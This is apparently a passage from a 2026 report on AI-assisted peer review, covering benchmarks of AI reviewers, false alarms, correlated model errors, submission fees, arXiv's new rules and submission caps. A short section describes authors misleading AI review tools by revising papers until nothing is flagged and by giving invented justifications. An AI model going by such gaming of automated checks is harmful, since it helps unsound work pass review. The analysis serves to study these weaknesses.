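Rerunning an analysis tests more. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a 2018 study of 204 papers from the journal *Science*. The researchers requested data and code from each paper's authors but could reproduce only about 26% of the papers. Another researcher tried to rebuild the methods of 255 machine learning papers from the text alone and succeeded with 63.5%. AI can now do some of this work. One AI agent tried to reproduce selected calculations from 111 published physics papers and raised substantive concerns about roughly two fifths of them, though these concerns may not all be errors.

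A successful rerun shows that the data and code produce the reported numbers, but not that the data are genuine or that the analysis answers the question. For example, a rerun of the vitamin D and depression papers described earlier could match every number, and the link between the two would still disappear in a fuller analysis.

*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* proposes that authors make each paper easier to check by including a "blueprint", a diagram that lists the paper's claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions and shows which supports which. Each referee now has to reconstruct this structure from the prose. If a blueprint took the author five hours and saved each of three referees two hours, it would save an hour overall, and more whenever another reader used it. So far only a prototype exists. A text generator could also draw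 a neat blueprint for an unsound paper, so referees would still have to check whether each piece of evidence supports its claim.

### How many errors AI reviewers find

An AI reviewer reads a whole paper and lists what seems wrong with it. To measure how well this works, researchers usually plant errors in real papers and count how many the AI reports.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) used psychology papers. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) covered eight fields, from econometrics to genomics. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve systems on astrophysics and machine learning papers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) tested a system built for a large AI conference. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram,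 Tyler and colleagues, 2026) used real mistakes that had forced authors to correct or retract their papers.

| Papers | Errors | Found by the best system |
|---|---|---|
| 10 in psychology | 100 planted | 71% |
| Eight fields | planted | 72% |
| 15 in astrophysics | 177 planted | 71% |
| 15 in machine learning | 180 planted | 81% |
| AI conference papers | 783 planted | 64% |
| 26 in mathematics and computer science | 29 real | 90% |

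The figures depend heavily on which errors the researchers chose. The AI models caught nearly all the errors in Litvak's first set, so Litvak made harder ones. Zubeldia and colleagues included errors as small as typos, and most systems did better on blatant errors than on subtle ones. The 90% figure comes from Google's test of its own tool on only 29 errors. These errors were already public, so the model's training data may have included discussions of some of them.

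The choice of model mattered most. With the same one-sentence instruction, GPT-5.5 found 61% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. All these tests used models available by the summer of 2026. GPT-6 has been released since, so current systems probably find more of the errors.

Tools also helped, particularly where a partial check was possible. In the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 with detailed instructions found 79% of the numerical errors by reading alone, and 91% when it could also write and run code. A system that had to retrieve and read the cited papers found 47% of the citation errors, while no other system found more than 27%. This advantage disappeared on machine learning papers, apparently because the models had already learned that literature well.

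Seven of Litvak's 100 errors were missed by every system. In all seven, Litvak had deleted something from a paper instead of inserting a mistake. In one paper, Litvak deleted the statement that the authors had reported every measure they took and every participant they excluded. A careful referee might have asked about the omission, because authors who try many analyses and report only the best one would leave out the same information.

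These studies did not give the same papers to human referees, so the percentages can't show whether AI reviewers find more errors than people do. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* notes that human peer review detects fewer errors than people commonly assume.

### The AAAI-26 trial

The first large trial of AI reviews took place at AAAI-26, a conference that received more than 30,000 submissions. Biswas and colleagues gave each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review one clearly labeled AI review. The system could run code and search the web, and it examined each paper in five stages that covered matters such as the evaluation and technical correctness. It then criticized and revised its draft. Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper.

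The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations, and each paper still had at least two human reviewers. The trial therefore tested AI as an extra reviewer and can't show what would happen if AI replaced human reviewers.

The organizers received 5,834 responses to a voluntary survey, about 2,000 on AI reviews and the rest on human ones. Among respondents who rated the AI reviews, 54% found them useful and 20% did not. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents scored AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human reviews for identifying technical errors. But they also thought the AI reviews were more likely to focus on minor issues and to contain technical errors themselves.

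About 47% of the reviewers and senior committee members agreed that the AI had raised concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed something a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper. An extra review that changes few decisions may still help authors improve their papers, but it doesn't reduce the work of the people who decide.

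### Checking the reviewer's comments

An AI reviewer's comments are also plausible content that somebody has to check. The best system in Litvak's test made 512 comments on the ten papers, at 30 cents per paper. If an editor needed five minutes to judge each comment, one paper would take more than four hours. Litvak did not measure how many comments were wrong, and some comments that matched no planted error may have identified real flaws in the original papers.

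Other studies suggest that wrong comments are common enough to matter. Nguyen and colleagues put one system on a public website, where it reviewed 1,100 papers. About 59% of users' votes on its comments were positive, and most complaints were about false alarms and nitpicking. Zubeldia and colleagues found false-positive rates below 10% for most systems on papers without planted errors.

Even if an AI reviewer's comments are rarely wrong, many sound papers can receive a false report of a serious error. Suppose the reviewer makes ten comments on each sound paper, and each comment independently has a 5% chance of being such a report. About 40% of sound papers would then receive at least one, and a journal that automatically rejected every paper with a reported error would reject those papers.

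In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), researchers asked three freely available models whether published articles contained "clear errors". One model reported them in almost every article, and another in over 90% of the articles from six of the eight journals tested. These two models would be nearly useless as filters because they would reject sound and unsound papers alike.

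Because authors know their own work, they can use imperfect comments more easily than referees can. Google offered its tool to authors before they submitted papers to two computer science conferences. More than 90% of survey respondents found the feedback mostly or very helpful, though only 56% at one conference and 65% at the other considered it mostly or entirely factual. At the more theoretical conference, 12% said the tool had found significant errors in their theoretical results, as did 35% at the other.

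If authors correct the errors the tool finds, referees receive better papers. But a journal that then runs the same tool will find few more, because the remaining errors are mostly ones the tool misses.

### Misleading an AI reviewer

A producer can also use a review tool to make an unsound paper look better, by revising it until the tool flags no more problems. The tool then works like the private copy of a filter described earlier.

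You et al. cite an experiment at the NeurIPS 2024 conference in which an AI assistant checked authors' answers to a checklist of good research practices. The assistant improved compliance, but authors could satisfy it with invented justifications because it judged what they wrote and could not check what they had done.

You et al. argue that AI should check evidence, for example by running code, instead of imitating human reviews. A tool trained to predict referees' scores would reproduce their habits, including their reliance on appearances. Results from Zubeldia et al. are consistent with this. They tested two small models built for reviewing, one of them trained on about 79,000 human reviews, and each found less than 3% of the planted errors, though the models' small size may explain much of the failure.

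Automatic checks for originality have a similar weakness. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a test of ten systems that score how new a paper's claims are. The systems detected copied or paraphrased claims more reliably than claims assembled from several earlier papers.

### AI-text detectors

Some checkers screen out AI-generated text without judging its quality. The low error rates given earlier for Pangram's text detector and Deezer's music detector come from the companies themselves. A detector that works on one model's unedited output may also do worse on a newer model's output or on text that a person has revised. Even a low error rate can produce many mistakes when a detector checks a lot of text. If people wrote 60,000 of a conference's reviews, wrongly flagging 1% of them would lead to 600 false accusations.

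Even a perfect detector would show only whether AI wrote a proof, not whether the proof is correct. On the day Alpöge released the AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. An expert had been reading the draft for months. Within about eight hours, several people reported problems they had found in it with the help of AI models. A detector could have classified both proofs correctly, and a journal that relied on it would have rejected the AI-generated proof, which computers had verified.

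Detecting AI-written items helps a checker only to the extent that they are more often unsound than human-written ones. Suppose a journal receives 100 AI-written papers, of which 60 are unsound, and 100 human-written papers, of which 40 are unsound. If it rejects every AI-written paper, the unsound share of what it accepts falls from 50% to 40%, but it also loses 40 of the 100 sound papers. Knowing how a text was written can be more useful for checking whether a conference referee did the work personally, or whether several papers are independent.

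### Errors that AI systems share

A second filter helps most when its errors are independent of the first one's, but the errors of different AI models are only partly independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine AI models on questions with known answers. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the questions, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. The nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Using models from different families or changing the instructions did not remove the shared errors.

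Combining AI reviewers finds more errors than using one, but it also combines their false alarms. In Litvak's test, the best system found 71 of the 100 errors and all the systems together found 93. In the test by Nguyen and colleagues, the best model found 72% and six models together found 83%. The systems tended to miss the same errors. All eleven in Litvak's ranking missed seven of the 100, but if they had missed errors independently, the chance that a given error escaped all of them would have been about 1 in 6,500.

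Kuhle studied how shared errors affect AI summaries. Readers who can't keep up with a field may ask an AI system what most of the papers conclude. In Kuhle's model, the papers address a yes-or-no question, and the summary reports the majority answer. The careful papers' answers are independent and each is right with probability *q*, while a fraction *s* of the papers all give the same answer, copied from one AI.

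If the AI's answer is right, the majority is right too. If it is wrong, the only correct papers are the careful ones that got it right, which make up *q*(1 − *s*) of the total. They are a majority only if

*s* < 1 − 1/(2*q*)

When careful papers are right 80% of the time, a summary that follows the majority of papers can be right despite an AI error only if fewer than 37.5% of the papers copy the AI. Suppose there are 1,000 papers and the AI is wrong. If 300 papers copy it, 560 of the 700 careful papers are right, which is a majority of the 1,000, so the summary is right. If 400 copy it, only 480 of the 600 careful papers are right, so the summary is wrong. Collecting more papers in the same proportions doesn't help. Above 37.5%, the summary is wrong whenever the AI is, and everyone who uses the summary makes the same mistake.

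AI review can lower the limit. Suppose an AI referee accepts every paper that agrees with its own answer but only a fraction *r* of those that disagree. When the AI is wrong, the papers that disagree with it are the correct ones. The limit becomes

*s* < 1 − 1/(*q*(1 + *r*))

If the referee accepts half of the papers that disagree, the limit falls from 37.5% to about 17%. With 200 copied papers out of 1,000, 640 of the 800 careful papers are right, but the referee accepts only 320. It also accepts the 200 copied papers and the 160 careful ones that contain the same mistake, so the wrong answer wins by 360 to 320. If the referee accepts fewer than a quarter of the papers that disagree, the summary repeats the AI's mistake even when there are no copied papers.

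Kuhle suggests drawing summaries from unrefereed preprints, which restores the 37.5% limit. A summary could also give copied papers less weight. If half the papers are copies, each copy must get less than 60% of the weight of a careful paper, and the system must be able to identify the copies.

Real summaries can weigh the evidence in each paper instead of counting votes, and real questions often have more than two answers. Kuhle's AI referee is also an extreme case, because it is no more likely to accept a paper that disagrees with it when that paper is correct. A referee that verified a proof or reran an experiment could accept correct papers that disagree with it, which is another reason to have AI check evidence, as You and colleagues advise.

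### Faster checking and more submissions

Even an accurate tool may not shorten the wait for a review. Bichler and Gopal model reviewers as a queue, in which the average delay depends on their spare capacity:

delay = 1 / (papers reviewers can handle per year − papers that reach them per year)

AI can increase the spare capacity by taking over routine checks or by removing weak papers before they reach a reviewer. Cheap generation reduces it by bringing in more papers. The delay therefore falls only if

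capacity gained from faster checks + papers removed by better screening > extra papers that would reach reviewers

Suppose a journal's reviewers can handle 100 papers a year and 90 reach them. AI then lets them handle 130.

| | Papers reviewers can handle | Papers that reach them | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 90 | 5 weeks |
| With AI, moderate growth | 130 | 110 | 2.6 weeks |
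| With AI, rapid growth | 130 | 125 | 10 weeks |

In the last row reviewers work 30% faster than before, yet authors wait twice as long.

What a tool checks for matters as well as its speed. A program that looks for errors can't remove papers that are correct but trivial. If 300 trivial papers and 100 flawed ones would otherwise reach the reviewers, removing a tenth of the trivial papers saves three times as many reviews as removing a tenth of the flawed ones. Better screening can also discourage people from submitting weak papers, which Bichler and Gopal count as a benefit.

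They checked the algebra behind this result in Lean, but how well the model describes a real journal remains uncertain. The model assumes that AI checks take no time and never reject genuine work, so that human attention is the only limit. A real tool would save reviewers less time because of the false alarms described above.

### If checking gets cheaper faster than production

Faster checking could also ease the problem. In Kuhle's model of what to read, readers check a wider range of authors if the time per check falls by a larger proportion than the effort of writing. Checking may have more room to improve than writing. A text generator already produces a plausible paper in minutes, so a better one can save only minutes more, while a full check still takes hours or days.

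The part of checking that people still have to do limits how much time AI can save. Suppose a full check takes a referee three hours. If AI reduces this to 30 minutes, the same referees can check six times as many papers. Submissions to ScholarOne's journals were growing by 33% a year in early 2026, and at that rate they would take more than six years to grow sixfold. If the referee still needs two hours, because someone has to check the AI's comments and judge whether the paper is important, the same referees can check only 1.5 times as many papers, and submissions would grow by that much in about 17 months.

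## Making submission costlier

Checkers who can't keep up with submissions can try to reduce their number by requiring producers to spend money, put in effort or take a risk for each one. The aim is to deter weak producers without deterring strong ones, as the work of production once did.

Suppose again that an accepted item earns its producer $1,000. If a weak producer has a 2% chance of acceptance and a strong one has a 50% chance, a submission is worth $20 on average to the weak producer and $500 to the strong one. Any total cost between $20 and $500 deters only the weak producer. If a text generator makes the item for $1, a $50 fee raises the total cost to $51. The weak producer then loses $31 on average by submitting, while the strong one gains $449.

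A fee also makes repeated attempts expensive. If a filter wrongly accepts 1% of unsound papers, a producer needs 69 attempts for an even chance of getting one through. A $50 fee would raise the cost of those attempts from $69 to more than $3,500.

A submission fee takes none of the referees' time, whereas they would have more to read if editors demanded more ambitious papers. Achim considers a fee that rises with a paper's scope, so that weak researchers have less reason to imitate strong ones. In an example with two types of researcher, this fee lets the editor do as well as if quality were visible, once papers take little enough effort to produce. Achim also cites Lopez-Lira and Seyfi (2026), who showed that the right fees can prevent the losses that a surge of AI-assisted submissions would otherwise cause. To set such a fee, a real journal would have to estimate what publication is worth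 to its authors and how likely each kind of author is to succeed.

### Where a fee fails

A submission fee can deter weak producers without deterring strong ones only if the filter accepts strong producers' work more often. Suppose acceptance is worth $1,000 to each producer, and the strong producer has a 50% chance of being accepted. If the weak producer's chance rises from 2% to 40%, the fee has to be between $400 and $500 to deter only the weak producer. If that chance rises to 50%, no fee can deter one producer without deterring the other.

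Large rewards cause a different problem. If submitting a paper gives its author even a 2% chance at a job worth $100,000, the submission is worth $2,000. To deter it, the journal would have to charge more than that, and a strong doctoral student might not have the money. At the other extreme, a volunteer who reports a software flaw as a favor earns nothing, so any fee is a reason not to report it.

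Producers also act on what they believe their chances are. Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, cites a survey at a large computer science conference that accepted about 25% of papers. The median author predicted a 70% chance of acceptance. A weak producer with that belief would expect to earn $700 and would pay any fee that a strong producer would.

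Some journals have charged submission fees for years. *The Price of Submission* (Fourie, 2026) reports that 113 of 500 economics journals charged them in July 2026, including 68% of the top 50 but only 2% of the bottom 50. Fourie points out that rejected papers usually go to another journal. So a fee reduces total refereeing only if authors give up sooner or choose journals that ask for fewer reports, and otherwise just moves some papers to other journals.

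Many publishers avoid anything that might put authors off. According to The Scholarly Kitchen (2025), a blog about academic publishing, those that measure success by the number of submissions consider even asking for data too risky. Since authors usually pay nothing to submit, publishers have to recover the cost of reviewing from subscriptions or charges for published papers. This may be changing. Lawford reports that the *California Management Review* introduced submission fees in September 2026, after finding that limiting the number of submissions was not enough.

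### Deposits

A producer who pays a deposit gets it back if the work was done in good faith, so someone who makes an honest mistake usually loses nothing. Suppose the deposit is $100, and the checker keeps it for 2% of a strong producer's submissions and 90% of a weak producer's. Each submission then costs the strong producer $2 on average and the weak one $90, far more than the $20 the weak one can expect to earn.

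A deposit has drawbacks. The checker decides whether each unsound item was careless or an honest mistake, and gains money by calling it careless. The producer still needs $100 up front. Most strong producers get their deposits back, so they contribute little toward the cost of checking their work.

A simpler rule is to refund the fee for every accepted paper, since this requires no judgment about good faith. *Hidden Actions and Hidden Information in Peer Review* (2025) notes that several economists have recommended this. In the example, the strong producer would then pay only half the time, so any fee from about $20 to $998 would separate the two producers, compared with a maximum of $499 without refunds. But under this rule, honest authors whose papers fall just short would lose the whole fee.

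The *Journal of Finance* refunds the fee when an editor rejects a new paper without sending it to referees. This is fair in that authors pay only if they use the referees' time. But the fee does little to discourage papers that an editor can reject at a glance, because their authors get the money back.

Curl's maintainers considered charging for security reports and refunding the fee for proper ones. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg agreed that this would probably reduce the number of bad reports considerably, but objected that a fee seemed hostile for a project that wanted to be open to everyone, that neither curl nor HackerOne had a system for collecting it, and that managing money is a pain. A fee became even harder to justify after curl ended its bounty, because reporters would have been paying to help the project with no chance of a reward.

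### Charging for email

Computer scientists considered a similar measure for email long before generative AI. In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, Dwork and Naor (1992) proposed requiring the sender's computer to solve a small puzzle for each message. The puzzle would take some computation to solve but almost none to check.

Hashcash, which Adam Back proposed in 1997, required the sender's computer to solve a puzzle for each email. The computer combined the recipient's address with one number after another and ran each combination through a formula that produces a scrambled code. It stopped when a code began with enough zeros. Finding 20 binary zeros takes about a million tries on average, but the recipient can confirm the answer with one calculation. If each puzzle takes a second, someone who sends ten emails a day won't notice the delay, but a spammer who sends ten million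 a day will need about 116 computers running constantly.

Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *Proof-of-Work Proves Not to Work*, asked how hard the puzzles would have to be to deter spammers. They calculated this twice, once from what spammers could afford to pay for computing and once from how much computing spammers could steal by breaking into other people's computers, and got similar answers. They then looked at records from a large internet provider and found that puzzles this hard would have prevented many legitimate senders from sending their usual amount of email.

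Suppose a spammer controls 100,000 hijacked computers. Limiting the spammer to ten million messages a day would require a puzzle for each message that takes more than 14 minutes to solve. A legitimate sender with one computer could then send only 100 messages a day, too few for many businesses and mailing lists. The burden would fall mostly on the wrong people, because the spammer would be using other people's computers and electricity.

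Email providers instead reduced the spam that reaches people by checking messages automatically. They filtered messages by content, blocked known sources of spam, and adopted ways to confirm which organization had sent a message so they could judge senders by their past behavior.

### arXiv's four rules

arXiv doesn't charge authors. Its volunteer moderators check that papers meet basic scholarly standards, but they don't referee them. arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. arXiv's scientific director, Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier that rejection rates had risen, and that the number of papers held back for a closer look had risen even faster.

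Between October 2025 and October 2026, arXiv introduced four rules that make submission costlier without charging money.

| Date | Rule | Cost to the author |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Computer science review articles and position papers must already have passed peer review | Waiting for a journal or conference |
| January 2026 | First-time authors need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field | Finding an endorser |
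| May 2026 | Authors who submit unchecked AI output receive a one-year ban | Losing access if caught |
| October 2026 | Each person may submit two papers a month | Delaying or giving up other papers |

In *Attention Authors* (2025), arXiv announced that papers that survey a field or argue for an opinion must pass peer review before they can be posted. HKUST Library quotes arXiv's explanation that AI had made papers fast and easy to write, particularly those without new research results, which are the kind the rule targets. But someone who writes a position paper to join a current debate may now have to wait months to post it on arXiv.

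Until January 2026, a new author could often qualify to submit to arXiv with an institutional email address, such as one from a university. The endorsement rule was a response to fraudulent submissions, many of them AI-generated, according to Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council. He told *Science* that the main aim was to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish (Jones, 2026). AI hasn't made an endorsement much easier to get, so it can still work as a costly signal. But getting one depends partly on whom the author knows. A doctoral student can usually ask a supervisor, while someone outside a university may have nobody to ask, however good the paper is.

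### Bans for unchecked AI output

arXiv's ban works like a deposit, since careful authors can expect to lose nothing. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who announced it, said that it requires "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check what an AI system wrote. 404 Media quotes the examples Dietterich gave, which include invented references and comments that a chatbot addressed to the author, such as an offer to make changes to a summary.

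One offense is enough for the year-long penalty, but a section chair has to confirm the decision and the author can appeal, according to The Next Web. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that, after the year, arXiv will in some cases accept only work from the author that has passed peer review. It typically lifts this restriction after three such papers.

In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), research integrity experts supported the ban but warned that it may be impossible to police at scale. The Next Web describes a study that found an invented reference in about one in 2,828 papers in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026. If the later rate applied to arXiv's submissions in September 2026, about 146 of them contained an invented reference. Finding them all would have meant looking up 1.2 million references, assuming 30 per paper. Programs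 can do much of this checking, but authors can run the same programs before submitting. An author who removes every invented reference avoids the ban, even if the rest of the paper is unsound.

### The limit of two papers a month

arXiv already allowed each person only three active submissions at a time. Since October 1, 2026, it has also limited everyone to two new submissions per calendar month. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of a social network for mathematicians, summarized the terms. The limit covers all subjects together and includes rejected papers, but it doesn't count papers that a co-author submits.

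Large collaborations can therefore avoid the limit by taking turns to submit, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out. Five co-authors could post ten papers a month between them. People who write alone can't do this. Nee and colleagues found that single-author mathematics submissions had risen by 54.7% in a year, so the limit may still restrain part of the growth.

The limit probably affects few people, though. An author would need more than 16 papers in eight months to exceed two a month on average. In the first eight months of 2026, fewer than one in 200 mathematics authors had even ten, including papers their co-authors submitted. Authors who finish several papers at once will reach the limit more often.

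In October, the first month of the new limit, arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This was 4% more than in September. The limit didn't stop the growth, but one month of data isn't enough to tell how many papers would have arrived without it. Some prolific authors told the magazine there was an explanation for their output. Boboris describes the limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and decides what to expect of authors who use AI.

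### Caps compared with fees

Several journals and conferences have also introduced caps. Lawford and *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* give these examples:

| Journal or conference | Most papers per author |
|---|---|
| *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory*, from 2027 | 3 a year |
| *The Accounting Review* | 8 new papers in 24 months |
| ICLR 2027 | 20 |
| CVPR 2027, a computer vision conference | 25 |

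A cap on submissions makes authors choose among their own papers. For this to work, they need to know only which of their papers are best, and they may know that even if they greatly overestimate their chances of acceptance. Lawford cites evidence from ICML, a machine learning conference, that they do know this. Authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than the referees' scores did.

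Lawford compared a cap with a fee that brings in the same number of papers. Suppose each author has ten papers, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and referees have time for an average of two papers per author. With a cap of two, authors send their best two, which have an average value of 0.86. With a fee that deters authors from sending papers valued below 0.8, the average is 0.90. The fee does better because an author with four excellent papers can send them all, while an author without any doesn't submit.

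But the same fee is a greater burden for some authors than for others. If the burden is two thirds greater for half of them, those authors submit nothing. The journal then has to set the fee low enough for each of the others to submit four papers, and the average value falls to 0.80. In this example, the cap is better than the fee whenever the fee's burden is at least 36% greater for half the authors.

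Fees become less fair as AI helps people write more papers, because the journal must keep raising the fee to hold submissions steady, and more authors drop out. If each author had 20 papers instead of ten, a burden only a quarter heavier would exclude half the authors. Under a cap, each author can still submit two papers, chosen from a larger set.

However, Lawford's calculation treats the number of authors as fixed, and a cap can't stop many weak producers from each sending a few papers. Suppose 100 strong producers, whose papers are sound 90% of the time, send one paper each, and 1,000 weak producers, whose papers are sound 1% of the time, send ten each. A cap of two papers per producer cuts submissions from 10,100 to 2,100, which saves referees much work. But about 95% of the remaining papers are unsound, compared with 98% before.

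### Limits at a large conference

*Change the Funnel* simulated several limits on submissions at a conference like NeurIPS, where three referees each spend about two hours on every paper. The caps that conferences have adopted would save very little time. ICLR found that its limit of 20 would have affected fewer than one in 500 of the authors who submitted the year before.

In the simulation, a strict cap of two papers per lead author saved 24% of referees' time. Authors mostly dropped their weaker papers, but also about 6% of the papers in the top 3%. This result depends on the assumption that authors judge their own papers more accurately than a referee does.

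Limits based on past success did worse. For 2027, ICLR allows authors who have never published at a major conference or journal to submit only one paper none of whose authors qualifies as a referee. In the simulation, a version of this rule saved about 4% of referees' time. Newcomers to the field led 76% of the papers it blocked, although they made up 29% of all authors and were as able as everyone else.

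A stricter rule required at least one author to have had a paper accepted before. It saved 10% of referees' time but blocked one in ten of the best papers. Past acceptance was a poor guide to ability because the earlier reviews were so noisy. In the simulation, authors with an accepted paper were on average only about a tenth of a standard deviation more able than those without one.

### Paying with reading time

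*Change the Funnel* proposes that authors pay for submission by reading other people's papers. Each submission names one of its authors as a reader, who owes about 3.4 hours of work. For every 1,000 submissions, the review would have three stages:

1. An AI system checks each paper for clarity and basic soundness, and turns back 200.
2. The readers compare short summaries of the other 800, which the AI drafts and the authors correct. Each reader puts ten summaries in order in about an hour, and 20 readers see each summary. The best 300 papers go through.
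3. Three readers review each of these 300 papers in full, and the conference accepts 245.

The second stage takes 1,600 hours and the third 1,800. Full reviews of all 1,000 papers would take 6,000 hours. In the simulation, the staged process accepted 95.5% of papers ranked between the top 3% and the top 10%, compared with 74% under the present system. Authors whose papers fail at either of the first two stages receive no written review.

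These figures depend on how accurate the new judgments are, which nobody has measured. The simulation assumes that a summary's rank in a set of ten and the AI check are each as informative as a full review. *Change the Funnel* reports that the staged process keeps its advantage even if these assumptions are far from accurate.

The simulation also assumes that the new readers are as good as today's referees, which is doubtful if many of the submissions are poor. If paper mills sent in most of the papers, they would also supply most of the readers, who might be unable to judge research or might favor each other's work. There might then be too few competent readers, even though the total number of readers would keep up with the number of papers.

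### Volunteering for a lottery

Tang and colleagues studied a lottery as a thought experiment. Authors can choose to enter a paper, and the journal rejects a fixed share of the entries, such as 10%, without reading them. Referees then have fewer papers to read and can judge them more accurately.

An author might enter a weak paper in the lottery because it has little chance of acceptance anyway, and because the author also wants to read a better literature. In the model, authors enter all papers below a certain quality and none above it. Doubling the noise in reviews reduces the average quality of accepted papers by 22%, and the best possible lottery more than offsets this loss.

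The result depends on how much referees' workload affects their accuracy. Tang and colleagues assumed that noise grows with the eighth power of the number of papers reviewed, though they had little data to calibrate this. Under that assumption, a journal could undo a doubling of noise by rejecting about 8% of papers unread. If noise grew only in proportion to the number of papers, the journal would have to reject half of them. ICLR's reviews became only slightly noisier as the conference grew, so noise may grow even more slowly than that.

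The lottery also depends on authors caring about more than their own publications. If they care nine times as much about publishing as about the quality of the literature, almost none of the possible improvement happens. People who mass-produce papers would have no reason to enter.

### Lost access and saved time

Every barrier to submission keeps out some sound work. Munger argues in *Peer Review 2027* that fees and similar obstacles may still be necessary, because authors can otherwise flood journals and leave the evaluation to others, but acknowledges that fees favor people with more money. Longer waits for a decision can also discourage weak submissions, but they are hardest on researchers who need a publication before their contract ends. *Hidden Actions and Hidden Information in Peer Review* cites a proposal to combine fees with delays, so that neither wealthy nor tenured authors gain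 too much of an advantage.

Whether a barrier is worth the sound papers it keeps out depends mainly on how overloaded the checkers are. Suppose 100 strong and 1,000 weak producers, with the same abilities as before, send one paper each, and 90 of the strong producers' papers and ten of the weak producers' are sound. A fee that deters only the weak producers loses ten sound papers and, if a full check takes three hours, saves 3,000 hours of checking.

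If the referees have 3,300 hours, they can check all 1,100 papers and accept all 100 sound ones even if the journal charges no fee. The journal then has to decide whether using a fee to save 300 hours of work is worth losing one sound paper.

If the referees have only 330 hours, they can check 110 papers. Without a fee, if they choose those papers at random and reject the rest unread, they accept about ten sound ones. With the fee, only the 100 papers from strong producers arrive, so the referees can check them all and accept 90. Even if the fee also drives away half the strong producers, the referees accept 45 sound papers, more than four times as many as without a fee.
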